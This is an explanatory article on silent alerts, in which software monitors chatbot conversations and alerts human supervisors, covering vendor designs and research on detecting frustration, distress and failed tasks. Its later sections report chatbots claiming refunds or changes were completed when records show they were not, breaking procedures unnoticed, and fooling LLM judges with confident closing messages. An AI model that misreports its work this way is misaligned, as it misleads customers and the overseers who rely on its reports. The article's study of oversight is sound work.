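# Silent Alerts from Customer Service Chatbots to Human Agents

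## What is a silent alert, and how does it reach a service agent?

A silent alert is a message, hidden from the customer, that draws an employee's attention to the customer's conversation with a chatbot. Companies use these alerts in online chat and on phone lines where software does most of the talking and a few people stand by in case it fails. Call centres staffed by people use similar tools. Salesforce's *Empower your team with real time supervision*, a training page for managers of human staff, describes flags that employees raise to get help, private tips from the manager, and a button that lets the manager listen to a live call without the customer hearing them. Salesforce extended this kind of supervision to chatbots in its spring 2025 release. Before then, according to UnofficialSF's *Announcing Live AI Agent Monitoring for Supervisors*, when a chatbot needed help, the conversation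 went straight to front-line staff and supervisors never saw it.

Suppose a customer of a furniture shop has two open orders, a lamp for 40 euros and a desk for 310. The lamp arrives broken, and the customer uses the chat window on the shop's site to ask for a refund. The chatbot replies that it has refunded the desk. The customer writes that the broken item was the lamp, but the chatbot apologises and confirms the desk refund again. The customer objects in capitals, and the chatbot replies that the desk's delivery has been cancelled. No messages appear for a couple of minutes. The next message correctly says that the refund for the lamp is on its way and that the desk will arrive on Thursday after all. It appears under the same name and icon as the earlier replies.

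The list on the employee's screen is empty at first because it shows only conversations that the software has picked out. When the customer objects for the second time, a card appears with a note that the customer is repeating a request and seems angry. The employee is busy with another conversation and opens the card seventy seconds later, after the chatbot has cancelled the desk order. She reads back through the messages, presses a button that stops the chatbot, restores the order and types the last message herself.

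The *chatbot* is the software that talks to the customer, and here it can also issue refunds and cancel deliveries. The *service agent* is the human employee or contractor who serves customers. Vendors' manuals use "agent" for both people and software, but below, a service agent is always a person. She is a *supervisor* while her task is to watch chatbot conversations and step in when needed. The *monitor* is the software that reads the live conversation and determines whether a person should look at it. The *trigger* is the condition for raising an alert, here a repeated objection in an angry tone, and the *silent alert* is the card on the supervisor's screen. A *handoff* is any transfer of a conversation from the chatbot to a service agent, whether or not anyone tells the customer. A *takeover* is a handoff that the service agent starts by stepping into a running conversation.

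The customer in the example did not know that someone at the shop might be reading, that the software called a person at a certain moment, or that a person wrote the last message. The shop could have disclosed any one of these facts without the others. Existing products treat them differently. Microsoft's *Monitor conversations*, a page on supervising human staff, makes the companies that use the software responsible for telling customers that someone may monitor, record or store what they write. This covers only the first fact. In Google's sample script for a transfer, the chatbot says it will fetch a live person, which discloses the third fact but not the alert. Cresta's *Real-time supervision and guidance for your hybrid workforce* advertises messages from a supervisor that the chatbot relays word for word, so a customer may read a person's sentence with no way of knowing who wrote it.

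### The path from message to record

Google Cloud's *User guide* for supervisor assist, a feature that monitors chatbots, documents most of the steps. The software checks all of a chatbot's active conversations against rules the company has set and shows a supervisor only the ones that match. The first step is to get a stream of messages, which in this product comes from a phone call. The company has to attach a phone number and turn on a connection that carries data in both directions during the call. The data has to arrive during the call because a monitor that received the transcript afterward could grade the conversation but would be too late to rescue it.

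The system then checks whether to trigger an alert, using sentiment analysis or a tool that Google calls AI coach, or both, as the company chooses. Google Cloud's *User guide* for the related feature that monitors human service agents, which uses the same two kinds of rule, describes the format. Sentiment analysis gives each customer turn a score from −1 to 1, and a rule fires when the score crosses a threshold. AI coach works from a list of instructions, each with at least a title and a condition. A company can require both conditions at once or accept either. The sample rules set the sentiment threshold at −0.01, just below the middle of the scale, so a company that copied the sample unchanged would get an alert for nearly any sign of displeasure. The manuals do not establish how often rules like these pick the right conversations.

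Salesforce instead has the chatbot itself check the conversation and raise the flag. The administrator writes instructions in ordinary language into the chatbot's configuration, for example to flag conversations in which a customer asks for a refund or sounds frustrated. This is simple to set up, but it relies on the chatbot to notice its own misunderstandings. In the lamp case, a chatbot that had decided the customer meant the desk might well notice the capitals, but it would have less reason to flag a polite customer who gave up after one correction.

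When a rule matches, Google's software creates an alert, which is a short data record. It contains an identifier, the conversation it belongs to, the rule that matched, the score behind the match, the time, and a state, which is initially "created". The software publishes the record to a message channel, where the company's other programs collect it.

To receive alerts in Google's system, supervisors open a monitoring desktop and click a button to mark themselves available. The software then assigns calls to them in turn. According to Google Cloud, it assigns each call when the call begins, so every call seems to have a supervisor before anything goes wrong. The call appears on that supervisor's dashboard when a trigger fires. The system then doesn't have to search for a free supervisor, but the assigned one may be busy.

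Exotel's *Human-in-the-Loop Ecosystem* describes a second product, monitored bots, which handles the same step in a more elaborate way. Exotel, which makes contact centre software, gives monitoring to a separate group of people who can observe conversations, receive alerts and step in, but who get no ordinary calls. Each sees a ranked list of running conversations, with a visual alert on those where the customer's mood suddenly drops or the chatbot keeps giving the same answer. A setting called "attention span" caps the number of conversations that one person watches at a time, and another called "agent reserve" keeps a percentage of the capacity free for urgent alerts. As an invented example, a team of five with a cap of ten and a reserve of 20 per cent would have fifty places and keep ten of them open. Exotel applies these settings separately to each campaign, queue or type of request,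 and a conversation that does not pass through one of those points is not monitored.

Google's design shows the supervisor nothing until a rule fires. Exotel's always shows her a selection of live conversations, so she could in principle catch a problem that no rule describes. Catching one requires her attention, and her chance of doing so falls as the cap goes up.

The person who receives the alert then reads the conversation, usually with the help of a transcript and a machine-written summary, before acting. In Google's system, a supervisor who wants a person to take over the call clicks "Transfer to agent". In the sample configuration, the chatbot then says "Let me get you to a live agent who can assist you", and the call goes to a phone number that the company has chosen. The person who takes the call may therefore not be the one who read the conversation, and won't know what was said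 unless the company passes the context along. With Exotel's "barge", by contrast, the person watching disengages the chatbot and continues the conversation herself, with the full history in front of her.

An alert's path should end in a record. Google Cloud lets a company list its alerts by state, and its example shows two states, "created" and "acknowledged". "Acknowledged" means that somebody has noticed the alert. It doesn't show what that person did, or whether the customer got the money for the lamp.

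### What the service agent can do

The supervisor can choose just to watch, and that is often the right choice. UnofficialSF gives the example of a traveller who is annoyed that the fare includes no checked baggage. The chatbot flags the conversation because of the traveller's tone. The supervisor reads the transcript, sees that the traveller is annoyed about the fare and that the chatbot is already taking payment for a bag, and doesn't step in.

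A service agent can advise the chatbot privately. In ASAPP's *Human in the loop*, a manual for a customer service chatbot, the company's instructions specify when the chatbot must consult a person, such as before it makes a promotional offer. The chatbot then files a ticket with a type and a question. The ticket goes to a dedicated queue, where a service agent answers it or asks for more information, and the chatbot turns the answer into its next message. One person can serve several conversations at once this way. In Cresta's version, a supervisor can also send guidance that the chatbot did not request, which shapes its next reply. Cresta's *Designing the AI agent supervision experience* calls this a "whisper", after the call centre practice of speaking into an employee's ear during a call.

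Private advice complicates the containment rate, which is the share of conversations that end without a service agent taking part. Companies watch this figure closely, and Google Cloud's *Supervisor assist overview* lists a better containment rate among the benefits of supervision. A conversation that a supervisor rescued behind the scenes is not contained by this definition, because a service agent took part, but a reporting system that counts only transfers will record it as contained. The overview gives no figures, so we can't tell which way Google's customers count.

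ASAPP's *Approver Mode* holds each of the chatbot's messages until a service agent approves or edits it. ASAPP recommends the mode for sensitive rollouts and new types of request. The agent's edits also train the chatbot to match the company's tone. Of all the options, this one takes the most labour per conversation, because every message is in effect an alert, with no trigger needed.

The agent can take over the conversation permanently or temporarily. Salesforce's transfer button removes the chatbot from the conversation. Cresta lets a supervisor pause the chatbot, write to the customer for several turns, and hand the conversation back once things are stable. The agent can also follow up after the conversation ends, which is the only option if the alert arrives late or outside working hours.

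These actions fit into a scheme by Meincke and Terwiesch (2025) of the Wharton School. *Reimagining Customer Service Journeys with LLMs* sorts the ways of combining a chatbot with a human operator into six configurations, according to who answers the customer and who checks the answer. In configurations 1 and 2, the person answers and software audits, afterwards or in real time respectively. In configuration 3, the software proposes several answers and the person picks one. In configuration 4, it prepares a single answer, which the person approves and sends. In configurations 5 and 6, the chatbot answers and a person audits, in real time or afterwards respectively. The paper is a framework for managers and reports no measurements, but one of its examples for configuration 5 is exactly a silent alert, in which a second chatbot could follow the conversation and call in the operator when the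 first can't handle it.

| What the service agent does | Who writes what the customer reads | What the chatbot does meanwhile | Nearest configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches | Chatbot | Carries on | 5 |
| Advises privately | Chatbot, from her answer or in her exact words | Waits for the answer, or carries on | 5 |
| Approves or edits a draft | Chatbot and service agent together | Holds each message | 4 or 5 |
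| Takes over | Service agent | Stops, or drafts for her | 1 to 4 |
| Follows up later | Service agent, after the conversation | Has finished | 6 |

Meincke and Terwiesch don't clearly separate configurations 4 and 5. They describe a person approving a prepared message under configuration 4, but their example of configuration 5 is a hospital chatbot whose replies an operator must approve before they appear. The difference seems to be one of emphasis, whether the person is finishing her own reply or checking the chatbot's.

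More importantly, the silent alert limits the real-time auditing in configuration 5. In a system like Google's, a person checks only the part of the chatbot's work that the monitor has selected. Every other conversation is in configuration 6 at best, open to an audit some weeks later if anyone runs one. The monitor therefore determines which of the two arrangements each customer gets, and if it misses the lamp, no human oversees how the chatbot handles it.

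### A private question with a default answer

The customer has to wait while the chatbot consults a person. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) addresses this by giving the private question a fixed form. The protocol is a draft standard, at version 0.2 in June 2026, for recording work that people and software share. One optional part, also named "whisper", lets the chatbot interrupt a person with a narrow question. The message contains the question, a short list of permitted answers, a deadline, and a default answer if nobody replies in time.

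In the worked example, an employee asks a company's internal help chatbot whether parental leave applies to adoption in the same way as to birth. The policy document doesn't cover this, so the chatbot sends the question to the personnel department with three options: yes, no, or case by case (the default). Somebody in the department taps an answer in half a minute, the chatbot passes it on, and the software stores it for the next employee who asks.

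Shahid and colleagues distinguish this from a review, because there is no finished draft to approve yet, and from a chat, because the person can only choose from the listed options. A closed question is quick to answer and easy to log, and the deadline keeps the conversation from waiting indefinitely. "Case by case" is a safe default because it commits the company to nothing. If the question had been whether to pay a refund, with "yes" as the default, every refund would have been approved when no one was there to answer. In the example, the chatbot's message includes the default, so a company that adopts this form should set its defaults by policy rather than leave them to the chatbot.

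In another of the paper's examples, similar to the furniture shop one, a customer with two active orders wants to cancel one, and the chatbot asks a service agent which. The agent may be able to tell from the order history, but the customer certainly knows, and asking the customer takes no staff time. Private questions make more sense when the company has the missing knowledge or authority, as with the leave policy or a refund above the chatbot's limit.

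The protocol is even more useful for the end of the path. Every message the system accepts is recorded in a log that participants can add to but not delete from. Shahid and colleagues give an example log of a refund case with fifteen entries. A person assigns the ticket to the chatbot, which asks whether to refund or replace, and the person answers "refund". The chatbot delivers a draft, the person changes its tone and the amount of the credit, two colleagues vote to authorise the new amount, and a second program issues the credit and records the transaction number. Somebody reading this log a year later could see who decided what and in which order, which they could not learn from the word "acknowledged". The log cannot show that the person read the draft before approving it, and Shahid and colleagues list this among the things their protocol does not protect against. They also say that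 studies of real use still need to be done.

### Where the path breaks

The most common worry is that no agent will be free to respond. If the agents monitoring Exotel's chatbot are at their limit when a new customer arrives, the system sends the customer to the ordinary queue for a live person. Outside business hours, it offers a call back. Exotel claims "100% reliability" for this safety net, but customers sent to the queue may still have to wait. The rule also doesn't help when a conversation starts at a calm moment and goes wrong at a busy one. The reserve is meant for those conversations, but it can run out. Cresta's designers also had to plan for supervisors who accept a request and then don't respond, requests that come back after being marked resolved, and shifts with no supervisor online. They compare the task to matching drivers and passengers in a ride-hailing service, but publish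 no figures on how often these problems occur.

Alerts can also go unsent because of how the software is configured. Google's software publishes sentiment scores and alerts, and the company using it sets the conditions for each. One permitted combination sends scores only after an alert but never sends alerts. Google Cloud warns against this combination because it sends nothing at all. A supervisor would be unable to tell this apart from a day without problems.

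Products differ in what happens when a service agent does not answer the chatbot's question. Under CHAP, the chatbot continues with the default answer. When an ASAPP chatbot asks for advice, the customer is transferred to a live service agent if no service agent picks up the ticket within 60 seconds or responds within 300. Companies can change these default limits. In ASAPP's approver mode, the system approves and sends the chatbot's draft if the assigned service agent does nothing for 30 seconds. ASAPP tells companies that with these safeguards customers "always receive a human-verified message", but this is false when the timer approves the draft. The timer has a sensible purpose, since customers who are kept waiting will leave, but it removes the check exactly when the service agent is overloaded or has stepped away, and customers cannot tell a checked message from an unchecked one.

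A different risk in a takeover is that the chatbot and the service agent both reply, giving the customer two possibly contradictory answers seconds apart. The usual safeguard is to let only one party write at a time. Zendesk, which makes customer service software, gives every conversation one active responder and keeps the other connected systems on standby. Meta calls the same idea thread ownership in its business messaging. Meta's *Conversation Routing* gives the example of a marketing chatbot that sends invalid responses. A service agent who notices can have her own application take control of the thread, provided the business has allowed it to. Meta's *messaging_handovers Webhook Event Reference* tells developers whose application takes over from Meta's own chatbot to wait for the notice of transfer before replying, because an application also sees the customer's messages while on standby.

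None of these guards covers the interval between the alert and the takeover, when the chatbot is still handling the conversation. Google Cloud describes scanning, flagging and transferring conversations, but not pausing the chatbot. Cresta has a pause button, but a supervisor has to press it. In the furniture shop, the alert was correct and the service agent was competent, but the chatbot cancelled the desk order in the seventy seconds before the agent took over. Stopping the chatbot as soon as an alert goes up would have prevented that. It would also leave customers waiting after every false alarm, and a threshold of −0.01 would produce many of those. A narrower rule would let the chatbot keep talking and block only actions that are hard to undo. Shahid and colleagues sketch such a rule for refunds, in which a person must review any credit above a set amount before it goes out. A shop could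 apply the same rule to the cancellation of a 310-euro desk, and it would work even if the monitor had raised no alert.

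## How well can software spot a conversation that needs a person?

Unless a rule blocks an action outright, a supervisor relies on the monitor to pick out the conversations that need a person. Two measures of how well it does this are *precision*, the share of alerts that concern a conversation that needed a person, and *recall*, the share of conversations needing a person that set off an alert. A monitor that raised an alert on every conversation would have perfect recall but very low precision, while one that raised an alert only when a customer swore would probably have high precision but very low recall.

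Customers need a person for different reasons, some of which never appear in the chat text. The table gives an invented example of each reason, using the furniture shop.

| Trigger | Example | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a person | "Can I talk to someone?" | In the text |
| Misunderstanding | The customer says for the third time that the lamp broke, not the desk | In the text, mostly as repetition |
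| Negative emotion | Capitals, or a sharp tone on the phone | In the text or the voice, if the customer lets it show |
| Topic outside the chatbot's remit | A question about suing the manufacturer | In the text, set against a list of what the chatbot may handle |
| Danger or vulnerability | The lamp gave the customer an electric shock | In the text, sometimes only as a hint |
| Forbidden action | The chatbot pays a refund above its limit | In the log of the chatbot's actions, set against company policy |
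| Action claimed but not carried out | "Your refund is on its way", with no refund on the account | In the payment records |

A monitor that reads only the conversation may catch the first five. It is much less likely to catch a forbidden action or an invented refund, because the customer usually doesn't know anything is wrong and so gives no sign of it.

### The worst conversations

IBM researchers Sandbank, Shmueli-Scheuer and colleagues (2017) studied conversations that had clearly gone wrong in *Detecting Egregious Conversations between Customers and Virtual Agents*. They used chat logs from two companies, one helping customers buy online and the other giving technical support for software. Four specialists read 1,100 conversations from the first company and 200 from the second, and marked those "where you'd like to see a human jump in and save the conversation". A conversation counted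 as egregious if at least three of the four marked it. About 8 per cent of the conversations at each company met that threshold.

The team then trained a classifier on cues from both sides of the chat. It measured whether the chatbot kept giving nearly the same reply, whether the customer kept rephrasing a request or asked for a person, and how negative the customer's wording was. It also used combinations of cues, such as an angry message followed by a reply that the chatbot was "not trained" on the subject. On the first company's conversations, the classifier reached a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.79. Since 95 of the 1,100 conversations were egregious, that means roughly 160 alerts, of which 75 were correct, and 20 egregious conversations missed.

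A much simpler rule flagged a conversation whenever the customer asked for a person or the chatbot admitted that it couldn't help. Its precision was 0.28 and its recall 0.54. Nearly half of the egregious conversations contained neither sign, and most conversations that contained one were not egregious. The low precision is partly due to how "egregious" was defined, since a customer who asks for a person arguably needs one even if four specialists don't judge the conversation egregious.

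The cues still worked when the team moved the classifier to the second company without retraining it. Precision was 0.41 and recall was 0.81, although there were only 16 egregious conversations there, of which it caught 13. The recall of a classifier trained on the words alone fell from 0.56 to 0.06 after the move. Customers who aren't being understood repeat themselves in much the same way in a shop and on a help desk, but the words they use are very different.

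Sandbank and colleagues classified whole conversations after they had ended. To help in time, a live monitor has to judge from the first few messages, before most of the repetition has happened, so its results with the same cues would probably be worse than these figures.

Some deployed systems also look beyond the single message. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, describe a customer service chatbot in which a language model proposes a handoff and fixed rules determine whether it goes ahead. The rules use a running record of the conversation, including earlier requests for a person and clarifying questions. The team measured how often the system chose the right help article, but did not report how well the rules work because it had not fully labelled the handoffs.

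### Finding the right message

Researchers next tried to predict when to hand a conversation to a person. In *Time to Transfer*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2020) collected 7,500 customer service conversations about clothing and makeup from Taobao, the Chinese shopping site. Experts labelled every message as either normal or "transferable", meaning that the conversation should go to a person at that point. A message counted as transferable if the customer asked for a person, got an unsatisfactory answer or expressed a negative emotion. A message that repeated an earlier one could also count.

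By this standard, 92 per cent of the clothing conversations contained at least one point where a person should have taken over. The specialists in the IBM study wanted to rescue 8 per cent of theirs. Part of the gap may come from the chatbots or from how each team picked its conversations, but much of it must come from what the teams asked. The IBM team asked whether a conversation was a disaster, while the other team asked whether any message had gone badly. A company that buys a monitor with "90 per cent recall" should ask which definition the vendor used.

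Ordinary scoring treats a prediction that is one message early as completely wrong, which makes little sense when the purpose is to bring in a person around the right time. Liu and colleagues therefore devised a rule that gives partial credit. Let *d* be the number of messages between the predicted handoff and the nearest message that the experts labelled transferable, and let *T* be the tolerance, which they set to 1, 2 or 3. The credit for that prediction is

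exp(−*d*² / 2*T*²)

A handoff predicted at exactly the right message has *d* = 0 and gets a credit of 1. In the paper's example, a six-message conversation needs a handoff at the sixth message, but the software predicts one at the fifth. That prediction gets a credit of 0.61 with a tolerance of 1, 0.88 with 2 and 0.95 with 3. The usual measure would give it 0. A conversation's score is the average credit over all the handoffs predicted in it. If no handoff was needed and the software predicted none, the conversation scores 1. It scores 0 if the software predicted a handoff when none was needed, or failed to predict any when one was needed.

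In this form the rule treats early and late handoffs alike. A further setting, λ, lets a company penalize one more than the other. The rule divides the exponent by 1 − λ for a late handoff and by 1 + λ for an early one. With λ at 0.5 and a tolerance of 1, a handoff scores 0.72 if it is one message early and 0.37 if it is one message late, which suits a company that cares more about its customers' patience than its employees' time. A negative λ penalizes early handoffs more. The main results use λ = 0.

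The rule's weakness for silent alerts is that it rewards predictions close to any moment of trouble, even though the customer would benefit most from an alert at the first. In one conversation from the study, a customer tries to use a buy-two-get-one-free offer. The experts marked three transferable messages: the seventh, where the chatbot gives a long and irrelevant answer; the ninth, where the customer doesn't understand how to order; and the twelfth, where the customer asks whether any human is there. A monitor that flagged only the twelfth message would score a perfect 1, because its one prediction was exact. The team's own software flagged the seventh, ninth, tenth and twelfth messages and would score 0.90, although it would have brought in a person five messages sooner.

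On the clothing conversations, the software scored 0.73 with a tolerance of 1 and 0.86 with a tolerance of 3. Its F1, a stricter measure that is high only when precision and recall are both high, was 0.67, compared with 0.62 for the best other method the team tested. When the team removed the part that compares each message with earlier ones, F1 fell by 3.5 points on clothing and 5.5 on makeup. Removing the emotion score instead lowered F1 by 1 and 3.6 points, respectively. Repetition was therefore a more useful clue than mood in these tests, and it was also valuable in the IBM study.

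A year later, an overlapping team added the ratings that customers gave at the end of their conversations. In *A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2021) found that ratings tended to be lower when the transferable messages came later in a conversation. They built software that predicts the handoff and the rating together, so that each prediction informs the other. Its F1 score was 0.69 on the new clothing data, compared with 0.67 for the 2020 software, and 0.66 on the makeup data, compared with 0.61.

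The link with ratings is evidence that trouble near the end of a conversation strongly affects the rating, so a monitor that detects trouble only when it is obvious leaves little time for a person to step in. The link does not prove that an earlier handoff makes customers happier. The positions are where experts thought a person should step in, and a customer whose problem is still unsolved in the last few messages will give a low rating anyway.

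### Counting to three

A company might use repetition as a trigger, telling its chatbot to call a person once a customer has raised the same unsolved request three times. The hard part is deciding which messages count as the same request. "Where's my lamp refund?" and "I still haven't got the money for the lamp" are the same request, but "Does the refund go to my card?" is a new question.

Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, tested language models on this rule. Each of 371 customer support dialogues ended with a reply from the chatbot, and the model had to judge whether that reply followed the rule, escalating if required and not escalating otherwise. A small model, GPT-5.4 nano, was right 56 per cent of the time when given only the rule and the dialogue. Two large models that reason at length before answering, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were right 78 and 89 per cent of the time, respectively.

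The two researchers then split the rule into narrow questions. Their system turns a written policy into a short program that asks a small model these questions and does the counting in ordinary code. This raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4 nano to 82 per cent, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an inexpensive model, reached 91 per cent with the same program. The program also made the verdicts more consistent. On a separate task, identifying which items on a screen a user meant, GPT-5.5 changed its answer at least once in five attempts on 37 per cent of the examples. Two cheaper models using the program did so on 5 to 7 per cent. Consistency matters apart from accuracy, because a supervisor who sees an alert on one conversation and none on a nearly identical one will find it hard to trust either result.

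Companies now write instructions for their monitors in ordinary language. Given this result, a small model may apply an instruction such as "flag the conversation if the customer has asked three times" little better than chance, even though the instruction looks complete.

### Frustration

The furniture shop customer typed in capitals, which gave the monitor a sign of frustration. Most frustrated customers are harder to detect. *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues, 2024) studied 555 real conversations from one week of an automated phone service that books appointments and routes callers. The callers' turns averaged about three words. Three of the company's experts marked each conversation as frustrated or not, and about a third were. The team then compared several methods of detecting frustration, including the list of swear words and insults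 that the company was using at the time.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| List of swear words, insults and negative words | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Sentiment model, last message only | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment model, whole conversation | 0.34 | 0.92 |
| Classifier using repetition, length and similar features | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o with written instructions | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o with instructions and two examples | 0.92 | 0.66 |

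Every caller the word list flagged was frustrated, but it missed 99 per cent of the frustrated callers. The sentiment model flagged nearly everyone when it was given the whole conversation. One cause was that the chatbot's polite phrases, such as "I'm sorry", made the conversation as a whole look negative or obscured what the caller felt. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did much better, but its overall score fell from 0.86 to 0.67 when it was given only the caller's last message. This drop should worry companies whose rules score one customer message at a time, as Google's sentiment analysis does.

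All the methods had trouble with long negotiations. A caller who answers "no" to four proposed times may be calm and just busy on those days. GPT-4o also did poorly on very short conversations, where a caller gives up early.

GPT-4o's precision of 0.74 would be lower at a company where fewer callers are frustrated. It wrongly flagged about 17 per cent of the callers who weren't frustrated. When a third of callers are frustrated, correct alerts outnumber these mistakes by about three to one. If only 8 per cent of conversations needed a person, as in the IBM study, and GPT-4o made mistakes at the same rates, then in 1,000 conversations it would catch 77 of the 80 that needed a person and wrongly flag 156 others. A supervisor would find that only one alert in three was right.

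People don't agree very well on frustration either. The three experts had an agreement score of 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The handoff labels in the Taobao study scored around 0.9. It seems easier to say that a chatbot's answer was bad than to say how the customer felt about it.

There is less evidence on the sound of a voice. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues analysed the words of the calls and named speech as a next step. A transcript loses a sigh or a raised voice, so software that also analysed the audio might do better, but it might also misjudge people who speak a dialect or talk loudly. If speech recognition makes errors with a caller's accent, the caller has to repeat things, and a monitor that looks for repetition will flag the caller more often, perhaps rightly. The study gives no error rates by language, accent or dialect, and the Taobao results come from Chinese text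 alone. A company that serves customers in several languages would have to measure these differences itself.

### Customers in distress

Missing a sign of danger can do far more harm than missing a sign of annoyance. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that the British bank NatWest built for customers who report fraud, scams or disputed payments. The chatbot asks questions and sorts the case into one of these types, or marks it as inconclusive. A separate language model checks for reasons to end the automated chat, such as signs that the customer is vulnerable or wants to stop. It then guides the customer to another route, such as a direct phone line to a specialist team. Unlike a silent alert, this handoff is visible to the customer, but the detection problem is the same.

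The bank's researchers report precision and recall above 90 per cent in all the key handoff scenarios, without giving exact figures. These are the best handoff results in any of the studies so far, but they come from the least demanding test. The team tested the handoffs with a set of trigger phrases, which may catch a customer who writes "I can't cope with this" but miss one who is answering slowly because a scammer is dictating the replies over the phone. For the rest of the system, the team used about 3,000 synthetic cases, in which a language model played a customer based on the transcript of a real call. In these tests, the chatbot sorted cases up to 30.6 per cent more accurately than the bank's old phone menu. The tests are weak evidence of how well it recognises distress in real customers.

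In the study, experts from the bank and GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, rated conversations on several qualities. Their ratings agreed in 79 to 92 per cent of cases on factual matters, such as whether the chatbot followed policy, but in only about 60 per cent on empathy and frustration. Those were yes-or-no ratings, on which two raters can agree half the time by chance. Atreya and colleagues conclude that emotionally difficult cases may still need human checks. The system also blocks messages that are not in English, so if a frightened customer switches to another language, the message may be blocked before the software checks it for signs of vulnerability.

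### What the conversation doesn't show

A chatbot can take a forbidden action and still leave the customer satisfied. For example, if it changes a delivery address without checking who is asking, the chat can be short and friendly and the new address correct. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) cites work by Cao and colleagues, who found that chatbots had broken a procedure in 27 to 78 per cent of the customer service tests that an automatic grader counted as successes. To catch these violations, a monitor needs the log of what the chatbot did and the policy that applied.

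Advani's own study deals with *false success*, in which the chatbot says a task is done but the records show that it isn't. The study uses 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a public test of customer service chatbots. In each run, software plays a customer who wants, say, to change a flight or return a purchase, and the chatbot looks up and changes records. A program then compares the final records with the correct result. The runs used models from eight families, and 1,730 runs failed. Advani sorted the failures by the chatbot's closing message. In an honest failure, the chatbot admitted it couldn't do the task, asked whether to go ahead, or passed the customer to a person.

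| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

In the airline and retail tests, about one run in ten ended with the customer misinformed about their order or booking. The telecom figure is far lower, possibly because the simulated customer there can check the result independently. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since only one domain allowed such checks, and it had only 15 false successes. False successes made up 13 per cent of GPT-5.2's failures and 79 per cent of those of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that reasons before it answers. It tended to reason about why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. Newer models have since replaced most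 of these, so the shares illustrate the problem but do not describe any current product.

An obvious remedy is to have a second language model read the run and judge whether the chatbot completed the task. Advani tested five models in this role, with five kinds of instruction, and measured them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could not see the chatbot's closing message, compared with 0.58 when it could. Giving the judges the full task specification, including the expected actions, did not help.

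The closing message seems to have misled the judges. They correctly marked a run as a failure when the chatbot admitted it had failed, but marked it as a success when the chatbot had failed and announced a refund. When Advani compared the two kinds of failure directly, the judges were wrong far more often than chance would explain. They rated runs that ended in confident language as more complete, regardless of what had happened in the records.

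A far simpler program did better. It counts words and pairs of words in the conversation, gives more weight to those that are rare across the collection, and learns from labelled runs which ones are associated with false success. On tasks that were not in its training data, it reached an AUROC of 0.83. It takes about a thousandth of a second per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge. When it flagged the most suspicious 10 per cent of runs, it caught 72 per cent of the false successes, and half of its flags were right. When it flagged only 5 per cent, it caught 51 per cent of the false successes, and 72 per cent of its flags were right. The number of false alarms a team can handle depends on its staffing, but at these rates a person would have to check every flag.

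Advani reports that the program finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same number of flags. That comparison is unfair to the judge, because the published figures imply that about 45 per cent of its test runs were false successes, against about 7 per cent of the program's. Even a perfect judge that flagged only 10 per cent of such a sample could find little more than a fifth of the false successes, and this judge found 13 per cent. The program still scores clearly higher on AUROC, which does not depend on the proportion of false successes, but it had learned from labelled examples while the judges had only instructions.

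The study has two larger limits. The first is that the customers were simulated, and a real one may write back the next day to ask where the money is. The second is that the labels depended on the wording of the chatbot's last message. A failed run counted as a false success if that message contained phrases such as "successfully" or "has been" and did not admit failure, so a program that learns from words might just rediscover those phrases. Advani checked this in several ways. A human reader agreed with 91.5 per cent of a sample of 200 labels. Removing the 30 most useful words and phrases barely changed the program's score. A second set of 1,879 failed runs, from software doing errands in personal apps, took its labels from a database field instead of the wording. On that set, a similar program scored 0.95 and the judges scored at most 0.54.

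However, the program works less well on subjects it wasn't trained on. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, AUROC fell to about 0.67. A slightly simpler version recovered to 0.83 when given 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain. A furniture shop would therefore need to find some of its own false successes by hand before using the program to look for the rest.

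The judges in that study were also old by the standards of late 2026. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested newer models in a simulated back office of an online retailer. A language model worked through tasks such as paying compensation for late deliveries and cancelling recalled orders. Before each irreversible action, a second model saw the work so far and the planned action, and it could replace one such action per run. Five models each monitored 87 runs, 62 of which were heading for failure. They intervened in 59 to 62 of the failing runs and in 1 to 8 of the 25 that would have succeeded.

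This looks much better than an AUROC of 0.65, but the tasks differ. The monitoring models had an average of 17 chances to step in during each run, whereas Advani's judges gave one verdict at the end. Stepping in also didn't necessarily mean finding the mistake, as the replacements raised the success rate of the failing runs by only 31 to 46 percentage points. Seven in ten of the runs were failing. If only 8 per cent had been, the same error rates would have made between 21 and 68 per cent of the interventions correct, depending on the model. Even that range is rough, because there were just 25 good runs on which to count false alarms. No customer takes part in these tasks, and some of them concern warehouse stock. The refunds and cancellations are closest to a chatbot's work, and for those the study suggests that current models can often tell when something is going wrong if they see each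 action before it happens.

For high-stakes uses, Advani recommends checking the chatbot's claims directly against the records. In the furniture shop, a program could look for a payment every time the chatbot announced a refund, and it could detect a missing one without a language model. It would not have caught the mistaken refund for the desk, because that payment was actually made. The test program in tau2-bench is given the correct result of every task in advance, but a shop has only its records and the conversation, so it would still have to work out from the customer's messages that the broken item was the lamp.

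## When should an alert be raised, and how many can a team handle?

No matter how good the monitor is, a person has to read each alert, which costs money even when nothing is wrong. Raising alerts too rarely leaves customers with the chatbot's mistakes, but a team can only handle so many. The company has to decide how likely trouble must be before the software raises an alert, and have enough staff to answer the alerts that result.

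### The price of a review and the price of a mistake

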